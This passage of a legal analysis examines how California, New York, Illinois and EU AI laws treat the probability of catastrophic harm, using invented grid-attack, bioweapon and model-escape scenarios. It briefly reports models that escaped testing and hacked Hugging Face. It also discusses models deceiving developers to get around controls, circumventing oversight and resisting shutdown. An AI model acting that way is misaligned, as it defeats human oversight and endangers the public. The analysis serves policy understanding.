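There is a reasonable case against giving benefits much weight. The people whom an attack would kill did not agree to the risk and may never have used the model, while much of the gain goes to the developer as profit. The text of the ban mentions neither benefits nor costs, so a strict judge could have read it as setting a fixed limit on risk, whatever the benefits. But American law has long associated "unreasonable" with weighing costs against benefits, so the Legislature would probably have said so if it wanted a fixed limit.

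The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill would hold back AI that could protect people against dangerous models developed elsewhere. That protection is easier to compare with the risk than most benefits are, because both can be measured in lives. To show that its model would prevent more attacks than it enabled, a developer would need evidence for both numbers, and evidence of prevented attacks is hard to get.

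### The four factors for reasonable care

SB 1047 listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it had implemented and followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol and its implementation were inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- the quality and rigour with which it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

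All four were "relevant but not conclusive". They concern the quality of the developer's work, not the probability or severity of the harm, the cost of a safeguard or the benefits of the model. A court would therefore still have needed ordinary negligence law to decide how much safety that work had to achieve.

Having a weaker protocol than other developers could have counted against a company. Matching them could have helped, but it would not have been a complete defence. This is consistent with existing law. In 1932 Learned Hand, the judge behind the Hand formula, held that tugboat owners could be at fault for not carrying working radios even though few other owners carried them, because a whole industry can lag behind.

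For a very unlikely catastrophe, the last factor would probably have mattered most. A developer that estimated a risk at 1 in 100,000, recorded its reasoning and explained what would change its mind would have been in a much better position than one that wrote only "negligible".

### Penalties for harm, injunctions for risk

The main civil penalty applied only to violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for a later one. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximums were $20 million and $60 million.

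Legislators added this limit in August. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, the AI company Anthropic had asked them to remove civil penalties for violations that caused neither harm nor an imminent risk to public safety. Brookings described the change as preventing the attorney general from suing until critical harm was imminent or had already happened, and thought it greatly weakened the bill.

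That description overstates the change in two ways. The harm required for a penalty did not have to be a critical harm, so one injury caused by a violation could be enough. The final text also listed injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, as a separate remedy that did not require harm. Calvin notes that under existing California law a court can grant an injunction only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, which he considers a high but reachable bar.

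The change reversed the arrangement in the June version, which, according to the Assembly committee, required harm or an imminent risk for injunctions and damages but not for the civil penalty.

"Imminent" worked as a second likelihood element, stricter than "unreasonable". A 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of mass deaths might be unreasonable if an easy safeguard would remove it, but few people would call it imminent. The attorney general might have argued that "imminent" modified only "risk", so that any "threat to public safety" was enough, but a court could easily have read it as modifying "threat" too. On that narrower reading, a developer could have broken the release ban without facing the main penalty unless harm occurred or was imminent. An injunction would then have been the state's chief means of acting in advance against an unlikely catastrophe.

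### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom's objections concerned which models the bill covered and the evidence for it. He thought singling out models by cost and scale could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

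The complaint about basic functions applies better to the compliance requirements than to the release ban. Every covered model needed a protocol, tests and audits, however harmless its uses. But the risk that a model *will* cause a critical harm depends heavily on how people use it and what it has access to, so the ban already took some account of the context in which a model would be used.

Newsom also wanted regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science" and to guard against "demonstrable risks". He agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. These positions are compatible because tests can reveal a dangerous capability before anyone uses it. Together they suggest that he wanted evidence of a risk, but they don't set a minimum probability. A risk of 1 in 10,000 estimated from repeated tests could therefore meet his standard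 even though a guess of 1 in 100 might not.

### New York's deployment ban

New York's Legislature passed the first RAISE Act in June 2025. Its ban on deployment used the phrase "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and, like section 22603(c), did not mention care, so the same argument over negligence arises.

The Act's extra rule for harms that a human inflicts also brought in negligence, since such a harm counted only if better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it. Read literally, this means that if a model gave terrorists substantial help and no known safeguard could prevent that help, the resulting attack might not be a critical harm. The ban would then permit deployment of the model that most needed to be withheld. A court could have avoided this odd result by treating restricted access as a security measure or safety protocol. SB 1047 had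 no preventability condition, so under its ban the lack of a workable safeguard was a reason to withhold the model.

The March 2026 amendment removed the deployment ban and adopted California's "foreseeable and material risk" in place of the old phrase.

### How the three scenarios would fare

The table applies SB 1047 to the three invented scenarios, treating each probability as the risk that remains after the developer's current safeguards.

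| Scenario | Is the model reasonably capable of the harm? | Does the duty to take care over safeguards matter? | Does the release ban apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: grid attack, 1 in 200 a year | Yes | Yes, strongly | Probably, unless the developer reduces the risk |
| B: biological release, 1 in 100,000 a year | Yes | Yes | Probably not for a well-guarded hosted model; quite possibly for a downloadable one |
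| C: escape, 1 in 1 billion a year | Probably not | Very little | Probably not |

The grid attack is the risk most likely to keep a model off the market. Its developer could argue that the expected damage of $10 million a year is small compared with the value of a widely used model. But a court following section 291 would ask what the public gains from this version over a safer one. If limits on the model's access to outside networks would prevent most attacks, the developer could rely only on the value of leaving those limits off. That value seems unlikely to justify a 1-in-200 yearly chance of a $2 billion attack on a power grid. New York's first bill would probably have had the same result, since the model itself carries out the attack and the special conditions for human misuse would not apply.

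Whether the biological risk is unreasonable depends much more on how the developer releases the model. Safeguards have already reduced the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, and a developer that hosts the model can keep them running and improve them. If it also had thorough tests, good records and no obvious cheap improvement left to make, it would have a decent argument that the remaining risk is reasonable. If the developer lets people download the model, attackers may be able to remove the safeguards. Brookings reported in 2024 that determined people could do this to leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The risk would then return to something near 1 in 1,000. SB 1047 also required a developer's protocol to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, so the developer could not assume that the safeguards would survive. In New York, the developer could also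 have argued that a misuse this unlikely was not a "probable consequence" of its activities.

The developer would probably rule out the escape scenario when assessing the model's capabilities. An estimate as low as one in a billion is believable only if good tests have found no sign that the model can evade control. If the tests did find such an ability, the developer would need a new estimate, and the release ban might well apply. The text did not exclude one-in-a-billion risks, so someone could still argue that eight billion deaths make even that chance unreasonable. The attorney general would have had to make that argument in advance, because nobody would be left to collect a penalty afterward. That would have meant seeking an injunction against a danger that the developer's own tests had not found.

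## Applying "foreseeable and material risk": California, New York and Illinois

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's handling of a frontier model "will materially contribute" to one of the very large harms in the definition. A risk must be both foreseeable and material to meet the definition. SB 53 defines neither adjective, so lawyers have to look at how the Act uses the phrase, how the Legislature arrived at it, and what the same words mean in other areas of law.

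### What follows if a risk qualifies

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must cover "foreseeable and material" risks in its framework, its release reports and its summaries for the state, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about them. It can then release the model unless its own framework rules that out. SB 1047 was stricter, because a risk judged "unreasonable" could have kept a model off the market.

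An earlier draft was more explicit about this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes a duty on developers to publish their reasons for deploying a model when deployment "would pose a catastrophic risk". The Legislature later dropped that duty, but the drafters evidently expected companies to release some models that posed catastrophic risks. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, makes a similar distinction about New York, calling the first RAISE Act's duties to add safeguards and hold back unsafe models "fundamentally different" from duties to describe risks.

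The disclosure design came out of the SB 1047 veto. Newsom convened a working group under Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group endorsed no particular bill, but its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended "trust but verify", in which companies disclose how they manage risks and outsiders check the disclosures. Three weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments that turned SB 53 into a transparency law based on the group's recommendations.

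The working group was concerned that lawmakers might write useless rules if they acted on weak evidence, but might act too late if they waited for strong evidence. Disclosure is a way to get better evidence in the meantime. The group pointed to the energy industry, whose internal documents had described "speculative yet potentially irreversible consequences" decades before governments responded to climate change. Ziosi likewise treats SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. A law with that purpose would work badly if it covered only risks for which there was already strong evidence.

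But the group advised lawmakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger that AI models add to what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. The committee also asked whether there was "an evidentiary basis" for believing that a frontier model could cause the harms in the bill. Neither test sets a minimum probability. There could be good evidence that a model adds an entirely new but very small risk.

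### "Foreseeable" in California law

In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), the California Supreme Court explained that a harm can be foreseeable in negligence law without being more likely than not. It must be "likely enough in the setting of modern life" that a reasonably thoughtful person would take account of it. In that case, a drunk driver's car hit a telephone booth close to a busy road while a man was trapped inside, and the court held that a jury could find the accident foreseeable.

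How likely a harm must be depends on what the law would require the defendant to do. In *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993), a woman who was raped at work argued that the shopping centre should have hired security guards. The California Supreme Court required a high degree of foreseeability because hiring guards is a heavy burden. It added that a lower degree may be enough if simple measures would prevent the harm, or if there are strong policy reasons for preventing it. By that logic, "foreseeable" should be fairly easy to satisfy in SB 53, because assessing a risk is a small burden for a frontier developer compared with withholding a model, and every harm in the definition is very large. The comparison is imperfect, since an assessment by itself doesn't prevent any harm.

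#### Harms that experts have already described

Published warnings are strong evidence that a harm was foreseeable. In *Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016), workers had carried asbestos fibres home on their clothes, and relatives later fell ill. The court found this kind of harm foreseeable, partly because federal safety rules in the 1970s had already dealt with fibres on workers' clothing, so a company could not plausibly claim that the risk was unknown.

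However, a published warning does not by itself make a harm foreseeable. In *Finn v. G. D. Searle* (1984), a case about a drug's side effects, the California Supreme Court reasoned that if manufacturers had to warn of every possible risk, "no matter how speculative, conjectural, or tentative", doctors would receive so many warnings that the important ones would be less effective.

If experts have publicly described a harm, a developer can't argue that it was unknowable, but it can still argue that the harm was too remote to plan for. Everyone knows that a meteorite could hit a theatre, but few people would expect the owner to prepare for it. An expert account that explains how the harm would happen, supported by test results, is much stronger evidence of foreseeability than a bare statement that it might.

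SB 53 makes it hard to dismiss whole categories of harm. In its findings, which AGORA reproduces, the Legislature recorded "concern" that advanced AI could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. These categories cover all three invented scenarios. The July draft referred to "growing evidence" instead of "concern", so a company could argue that the Legislature no longer claimed that the evidence existed. The state could reply that the Legislature thought concern was enough to justify disclosure. The state has the better argument, because the Legislature kept all three dangers in the finding and wrote a law about them.

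Experience can also make a harm foreseeable. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after its own models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident, which Wiener considers a mistake. Part of the reason is probably that the Act's reporting rules cover loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, while the July draft also covered financial and property damage.

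An incident can make later harms more foreseeable even if nobody had to report it. After the Hugging Face hack, a developer could hardly call a model's escape from its controls unforeseeable. It could still argue that an escape that kills thousands of people was not foreseeable. The hack weakens that argument, but a single incident with no reported deaths does not defeat it.

### What makes a risk "material"

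In ordinary English, a material risk is one that is more than trivial. If a company's lawyer calls the risk of losing a case "material", the client will assume that losing is a real possibility. On this reading, "material" sets a minimum probability but doesn't specify what it is. It might be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

The alternative is to weigh the probability of the harm against its size. The best-known authority is the US Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Basic v. Levinson*. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied being in merger talks when it was, and shareholders who sold before the merger was announced sued. The Court rejected the clear rule that companies wanted, under which merger talks became material only once the two sides had agreed on price and structure. It held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on balancing the probability that it will happen against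 its expected magnitude for the company. A merger can be the most important event for a small company, so talks about one can be material even when the chance of a deal is fairly low.

*Basic* sets no minimum probability. It relies on an older test, under which information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. That likelihood concerns the investor's reaction, so the event itself can be unlikely. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Court also refused to set a minimum standard of statistical evidence. Reports that a cold remedy had destroyed some users' sense of smell could be material even though the reports were too few to be statistically significant.

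Suppose, purely for illustration, that a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of killing 51 people is just large enough to be material. Its expected loss is 0.051 deaths a year. If every risk with the same expected loss is also just material, the minimum probability falls as the death toll rises:

| Deaths if the harm happens | Lowest yearly probability that is material |
|---|---|
| 51 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 196,000 |
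| 8 billion | About 1 in 157 billion |

No court calculates materiality this way, and *Basic* does not require it, but the table shows how far apart the two readings can be. For the last risk, a de minimis floor of one in a million is about 157,000 times the minimum probability in the table.

California medical law is a closer comparison than securities law, because it covers disclosure of physical dangers. In *Cobbs v. Grant* (1972), the California Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about a known risk of death or serious harm from a procedure, but need not discuss minor risks that people commonly know to be very rare. Severity and probability both count here too, so a small chance of death can require disclosure when an equally small chance of a rash does not. But *Cobbs* concerned known risks, which doctors can usually estimate from earlier patients, and there is no such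 record for an AI catastrophe.

A Lawfare article on SB 53 offers a third reading, paraphrasing the phrase as a "foreseeable and physical danger". That reading does not fit the Act, although "material" can mean physical. SB 53 defines property to include intangible property, so a purely financial loss can count. The Act also uses "materially" to describe false statements, and a statement cannot be physically false.

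### Which reading suits a disclosure law

SB 53's ban on "materially false or misleading" statements uses the vocabulary of securities law, where information is material if it would matter to the people relying on it. A "material" risk could naturally be read the same way. This argument is suggestive at best, because the Act also refers to "material modification" of a framework, where "material" may only mean "significant".

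The Legislature also declared that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". If developers should take more care as the scale grows, it would be odd to treat equally likely risks of 51 deaths and 51 million deaths as equally material. This is the best evidence in the Act for weighing size as well as probability. But a legislative finding creates no duty, and this one contrasts due care with the transparency that the Act requires. The finding also covers only foreseeable risks, so a developer can still exclude a danger for which there is no real evidence.

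Another clause requires courts to construe the Act liberally "to effectuate its purposes". California courts often do this anyway with laws that protect the public. In *People ex rel. Lungren v. Superior Court* (1996), a case about lead in taps, the state's Supreme Court read such a law broadly even though violators faced civil penalties. Such a clause can help a court choose between two plausible meanings, though it can't add words to a statute. SB 53 is meant to inform officials and the public, and a reading that leaves out the largest risks because they are unlikely serves that purpose poorly.

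The definition's severity threshold sets only a minimum, and nothing in the definition requires a developer to ignore how far a harm exceeds it. This answers one respectable argument for requiring a minimum probability, which is that "material" must concern probability because the threshold already accounts for severity.

The drafting history helps the company more. The working group used "material risks", apparently in the ordinary sense, and the Legislature repeated the phrase in its findings. The July draft also let developers exclude models that "do not pose material catastrophic risks". Since a catastrophic risk already had to be material, the second "material" was redundant, which suggests that the drafters used the word loosely. The final Act has no such exclusion.

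Securities law also sets a minimum likelihood for one kind of disclosure. In guidance from 1989, the Securities and Exchange Commission told companies that they could leave a known uncertainty out of management's discussion of results if managers concluded that it was not reasonably likely to happen. The Commission added that the *Basic* test did not apply to that discussion. A frontier AI framework resembles the discussion because managers write about the future in both. But California's legislators did not adopt the Commission's explicit likelihood test, "reasonably likely", and chose "foreseeable and material" instead.

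The strongest practical objection to weighing is that it might fill reports with remote disasters. The US Supreme Court has worried about burying shareholders in trivial information, and the *Finn* court worried about doing the same to doctors. This concern is weaker under SB 53, which covers only a few kinds of very large harm. A developer could discuss loss of control in five pages without listing every way it might happen.

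On balance, weighing probability against severity suits SB 53 better than a fixed probability floor. A risk is material if a reasonable official or member of the public would consider it important, given its probability, its size and the evidence for both. This test does not require the fanatical reading, because such a person can discount an invented probability, however many deaths it is multiplied by.

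### Do companies have to "catastrophize"?

Michael Borgia, a partner at Davis Wright Tremaine, reads the phrase more narrowly. He told Cybersecurity Law Report that "foreseeable" and "material" in New York's version give companies flexibility to exclude from consideration risks that they can plausibly consider unforeseeable or immaterial. In his view, companies would not have to "catastrophize" about AI and could focus on realistic outcomes based on the facts before them.

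Borgia is right that the facts matter. A developer need not write about a danger if its only evidence is a story. But "realistic" is not in the statute, and it can easily come to mean "probable". Tests may provide good support for a 1-in-100,000 chance of a biological attack, even though the attack will almost certainly not happen this year. A developer that left this risk out would be judging it unimportant and would need to defend that judgement.

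Supporters of SB 53 have described its reach more broadly. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote with allied groups to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025. They quoted the working group's view that AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control have "unclear but growing evidence", and described these as the risks that SB 53 is meant to address and gather more evidence about. If that is the aim, a company should not exclude a risk just because the evidence is still unclear.

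Anthropic's letter of support appears in a later analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) of 11 September. The company described catastrophic risks as those that "could foreseeably and materially contribute" to mass casualties or large losses. This wording applies both conditions to the model's contribution instead of the risk, so a very unlikely attack would qualify if the model could foreseeably play an important part in it. The statute does not support that reading, because "foreseeable and material" plainly modify "risk", and a separate "materially" covers the contribution. Anthropic was summarising the bill for legislators and may not have intended a legal interpretation. Still, it had good reason to read the law carefully and saw nothing in it that obviously excluded improbable harms.

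The Act gives Borgia's clients some protection if they turn out to be wrong. The ban on false statements does not apply to a developer's good-faith statement if it was "reasonable under the circumstances". Since the Act does not define "foreseeable" or "material", a company that explains its narrow reading and applies it consistently would have a decent defence. The defence would be much weaker for a company that wrote "no catastrophic risk" without disclosing that it had ignored everything below 1 in 1,000. The exception also covers only false statements, so it would not excuse a framework that left out a subject the Act requires.

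### The higher bar for whistleblowers

The July draft protected employees who had reasonable cause to believe that their employer's activities "pose a catastrophic risk". By September, the bill required the activities to pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, and this stricter test became law. The Legislature also removed protection for contractors and limited it to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises these late changes for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

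The requirement of a specific and substantial danger is stricter than "foreseeable and material". If every catastrophic risk already met it, the extra words would be pointless. Federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger". In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court applied that phrase by looking at how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. It thought a danger that would cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" should not qualify. California courts don't have to follow *Chambers* but would probably find it helpful.

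The Legislature used a demanding phrase for whistleblowing but not for disclosure. A company should therefore be cautious about reading "material" to mean "substantial and likely".

Business groups objected to the whistleblower test for a different reason. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the test's terms were inherently subjective. They argued that researchers working on new technology may disagree strongly about what counts as a risk. They wanted a bright-line rule and preferred existing laws that protect employees who report illegal acts.

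The stricter test leaves a gap in employee protection, but the Act narrows it by separately protecting a covered employee who reasonably believes that the company has violated the Act's transparency rules. Suppose an employee believes that there is a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of the company's model enabling a mass-casualty attack. The danger may be too improbable to be "specific and substantial", so reporting the danger alone might not be protected activity. But if the company has published a materially false statement about the same risk, the employee can report that statement without showing a specific and substantial danger. The gap remains where the company has disclosed the risk honestly but the employee thinks it should be doing more.

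### New York and Illinois

New York copied California's likelihood element. The New York State Senate's amending text begins with "a foreseeable and material risk", and the fuller extract in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* matches California's definition word for word from there to the reference to death and serious injury. Both definitions cover the same activities, from building and storing a frontier model to using and releasing it, and both require those activities to play a material part in the harm. Davis Wright Tremaine says Illinois's definitions closely track those of the other two states, and Illinois's SB 315 has the same likelihood element.

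The surrounding provisions are less uniform, which could affect how courts interpret the shared words.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood element | "Foreseeable and material risk" | The same | The same |
| Finding on care "proportional to the scale" of risks | Yes | No findings section in the new article | No findings before the definitions in SB 315 |
| Whistleblowing | "Specific and substantial danger", or a violation of the Act | No provision | Expanded duties on internal reporting |

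The missing finding matters most. Without it, the Illinois and New York texts give less support than California's for weighing the size of a harm against its probability. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly copied California's sentence about proportional care, but SB 315 goes straight from its short title to its definitions. A developer could argue that Illinois lawmakers had seen the sentence and left it out, but that would not prove much, because legislatures often omit findings for reasons of style.

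New York's amendment also changed how much a risk must grow before a developer has to report certain incidents. The first RAISE Act covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Borgia pointed out that even a very small increase might have been enough. The amended law, like California's, covers incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls only if the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". If such an incident led a developer to raise its estimate of a mass-casualty escape from one in a million to one in 10,000, the probability would still be low, but it would have grown a hundredfold, and the developer would struggle to call the increase immaterial.

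The three states have good reason to interpret the phrase the same way. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states together make up about 40% of the American AI market, and a developer will probably want one framework that satisfies all of them. A ruling in one state would not bind courts in the other two, but lawyers there would cite it.

### How the three scenarios would fare

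The table treats each probability as the risk that remains after safeguards. The two floors are only examples.

| Scenario | Foreseeable? | Material with a floor of 1 in 10,000 a year? | Material with a floor of 1 in a million a year? | Material if size also counts? | "Specific and substantial danger" for a whistleblower? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: grid attack, 1 in 200 a year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
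| B: biological release, 1 in 100,000 a year | Yes | No | Yes | Probably | Doubtful |
| C: escape, 1 in 1 billion a year | Doubtful | No | No | Possibly | No |

The grid attack is a catastrophic risk on any sensible reading. A developer that omitted it from its assessments would have to argue that a 1-in-200 chance each year of $2 billion in damage is trivial.

The choice of reading matters most in practice for the biological release. This scenario is foreseeable because the Legislature named biological attacks in its findings and researchers have described how AI models could help with them. A floor of 1 in 10,000 would exclude the 1-in-100,000 risk that remains after safeguards. But without safeguards, the same model has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of enabling a release, and a framework must cover capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk. So even a company that adopted this floor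 would have to explain how it tests for the capability and what its safeguards do. If the size of the harm also counts, 10,000 deaths should normally be enough to make the remaining risk material, and the company should also disclose the 1-in-100,000 figure.

Whether the escape is foreseeable depends on how specifically one describes it. Models evading control is a foreseeable kind of event, and the Assembly committee noted that several hundred AI experts, including heads of major AI companies, had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. But if good evidence puts the chance at one in a billion, a reasonably thoughtful person might not plan for it. A court that followed *Bigbee* could then find the risk unforeseeable without asking whether eight billion deaths make it material.

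If the court did reach materiality, multiplying probability by deaths could make the more likely disaster immaterial. Under a stricter benchmark than the earlier one, such as a 1-in-100 yearly chance of 51 deaths, the minimum expected loss would be 0.51 deaths. The biological release, at 0.1, would be immaterial, while the escape, at 8, would be material. Few officials would find a report useful if it discussed only the escape, which is the less likely of the two. This is a good reason to treat materiality as a judgement about importance and evidence instead of a multiplication.

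Whichever reading is correct, a large frontier developer has to address escape. SB 53 requires its framework to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The developer therefore has to explain how it looks for such behaviour before it can conclude that the risk is negligible. If it then reports a chance of one in a billion, it should give its reasons, and that figure would be very hard to defend if its models had recently escaped a test.

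## Applying "systemic risk": the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can take a model off the market if its provider fails to. The likelihood element therefore has more serious consequences than in the three American state laws. It is also harder to find, because the Act splits it between two definitions and probability comes up again at several later steps in the Code of Practice.

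### Two definitions without a number

Article 3(2), in the text that the European Commission publishes, defines risk as a "combination" of the probability and severity of harm. Article 3(65) then sets three conditions for a systemic risk:

- it is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models;
- it has a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole;
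- it can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the businesses that build on a model and the people who use their products.

The first definition sets out the components of a risk, and the second identifies which risks are systemic. Neither contains a number. The word "combination" does not prescribe a method, so a provider can multiply probability by severity to get an expected loss or place the risk on a grid of likelihood and severity categories. Article 3(2) sets no minimum probability, so any probability above zero can form part of a risk.

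The Act's closest equivalent to a minimum likelihood is "reasonably foreseeable", which it does not define. Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as unintended use that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". This definition is circular, and it covers AI systems, the products that companies build around models, rather than the models themselves. But "may result" suggests a fairly low bar, and the definition confirms that misuse of a product can be foreseeable.

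The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, bans some systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. One test is whether such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design. This wording is another small clue that an outcome can be "reasonably foreseeable" without happening regularly. Otherwise, the lawmakers would hardly have needed "reproducible". The Omnibus left the definitions of risk and systemic risk unchanged.

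Whether the biological release in scenario B has a "significant impact" depends on whether impact means the harm if the release happens or the expected harm. A release in the EU would have a significant impact, but the expected loss is only 0.1 deaths a year, which is too small to be significant in a market of about 450 million people.

The better reading is to judge the impact as if the harm had happened. The definition already deals with likelihood through "reasonably foreseeable", and Recital 110 gives major accidents as an example of systemic risk, even though they are usually rare. On this reading, a low probability can stop an effect from being reasonably foreseeable, but it does not make a foreseeable catastrophe insignificant.

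### From computing power to a duty

Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The presumption depends only on the number of operations, so a provider cannot avoid it by showing that a catastrophe is unlikely. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

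The chairs of the Code's safety chapter worried that the threshold would come to cover too many models. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's text, they explain that they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, while some estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold and give providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

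Article 52 allows a provider to contest its model's classification as presenting systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can then argue that, "exceptionally", the model does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model keeps its classification and the provider must comply with the obligations that come with it.

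Low probability is a weak argument at this stage because the provider must show that its model presents no systemic risks at all. Evidence that a biological attack is improbable does not address cyberattacks or manipulation. A provider has a more promising case if its model was trained inefficiently. If the model used 3 × 10^25 operations but performs well below the leading models, its risks are probably not specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider that relies on its safeguards instead would be asking for an exemption from the duties that require it to maintain them.

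Those duties, set out in Article 55, require a provider to test its model, including with simulated attacks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The provider must also assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level" that may stem from the model's development, release or use. The word "possible" makes it hard to skip the assessment on the ground that a risk is improbable. Article 55 does not specify how far mitigation must go, but the Code does by requiring risks to be "acceptable".

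A provider that does not sign the Code must show that it complies in some other adequate way. For those that do sign, low probability matters at some steps and not at others:

| Step | Can low probability relieve the provider? |
|---|---|
| Presumption based on computing power | No |
| Contesting the presumption | Only if the model presents no systemic risk of any kind |
| Identifying the four risks that the Code specifies | No |
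| Identifying other systemic risks | Yes, if the effects are not reasonably foreseeable |
| Choosing scenarios | Partly, since the provider can leave out remote ones |
| Estimating probability and severity | No, although a low estimate may justify less detailed work later |
| Deciding whether a risk is acceptable | Yes, within the provider's criteria and safety margin |

### Identifying the risks

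Every signatory must identify four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. A provider that thinks its model has a negligible chance of escaping human control must still analyse loss of control.

For other risks, the provider first lists those that "could stem from the model and be systemic", drawing on five broad types: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then examines their nature and sources before deciding which are systemic. For example, a provider might list the risk that many firms using the same model make the same financial mistake at once. It can drop that risk if it finds no plausible way its model could lead to a serious financial crisis.

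The Code lists three essential characteristics of a systemic risk, taken from Article 3(65), and six contributing ones. The contributing characteristics include how fast the harm occurs, how hard it is to reverse, and whether a few people or events can cause disproportionate damage. Several of these fit rare catastrophes well. None sets a minimum probability, though under an interpretive recital, signatories are to resolve doubts about this part of the Code by considering both probability and severity.

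#### How the drafts changed

The first draft, from November 2024, listed the relationship between a risk's probability and severity among the features that describe the risk's nature. The final list of characteristics omits it, so providers now consider probability mainly when they estimate a risk they have already identified. This makes it harder for them to discard a severe risk early just because it seems unlikely.

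The list of compulsory risks became shorter during drafting. The first draft included large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, providers could choose whether to consider discrimination. The final text treats the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk rather than a specified risk.

That month, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act objected to the third draft in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology. They included Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the member states. They complained that the draft made it entirely voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and said the negotiators had never intended this. They also argued that once a model has been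 classified, its risks are inherently significant and should not be narrowed further by severity or significance.

The negotiators were right that the Act covers fundamental rights, since Article 3(65) names them. Their argument about significance is less convincing, because the same article makes significant impact part of the definition of a systemic risk. A provider of a classified model can therefore still ask whether a particular risk meets that definition. On the negotiators' reading, a provider could exclude a minor effect only by showing that it was not specific to advanced capabilities, was not foreseeable, or could not spread.

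The final Code partly meets their objection. Signatories must now consider fundamental rights when listing risks, and must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. But unlike the four specified risks, these risks must still pass the filter, including the test of significant impact.

#### Choosing scenarios

For each identified risk, the provider develops "appropriate" scenarios showing how the harm might happen. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, but lets the provider decide how many scenarios to develop and how detailed to make them. This is the step where a provider can most easily leave out a very unlikely catastrophe. For example, it could analyse loss of control through a scenario in which a model resists shutdown for a day, and never consider one in which the model escapes permanently.

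That choice would be hard to defend if tests had found signs that the model could copy itself to outside computers. Without such evidence, a provider could reasonably focus on less extreme scenarios that share the same early steps. A safeguard that stops a model from copying itself helps against both the day-long failure and the permanent one.

### Estimating probability and severity

The Code requires a provider to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm for every identified systemic risk, even if the provider thinks the harm is too unlikely to estimate. The provider must use state-of-the-art methods and draw on its scenarios, its model tests and information from outside the company, such as incident records and expert interviews.

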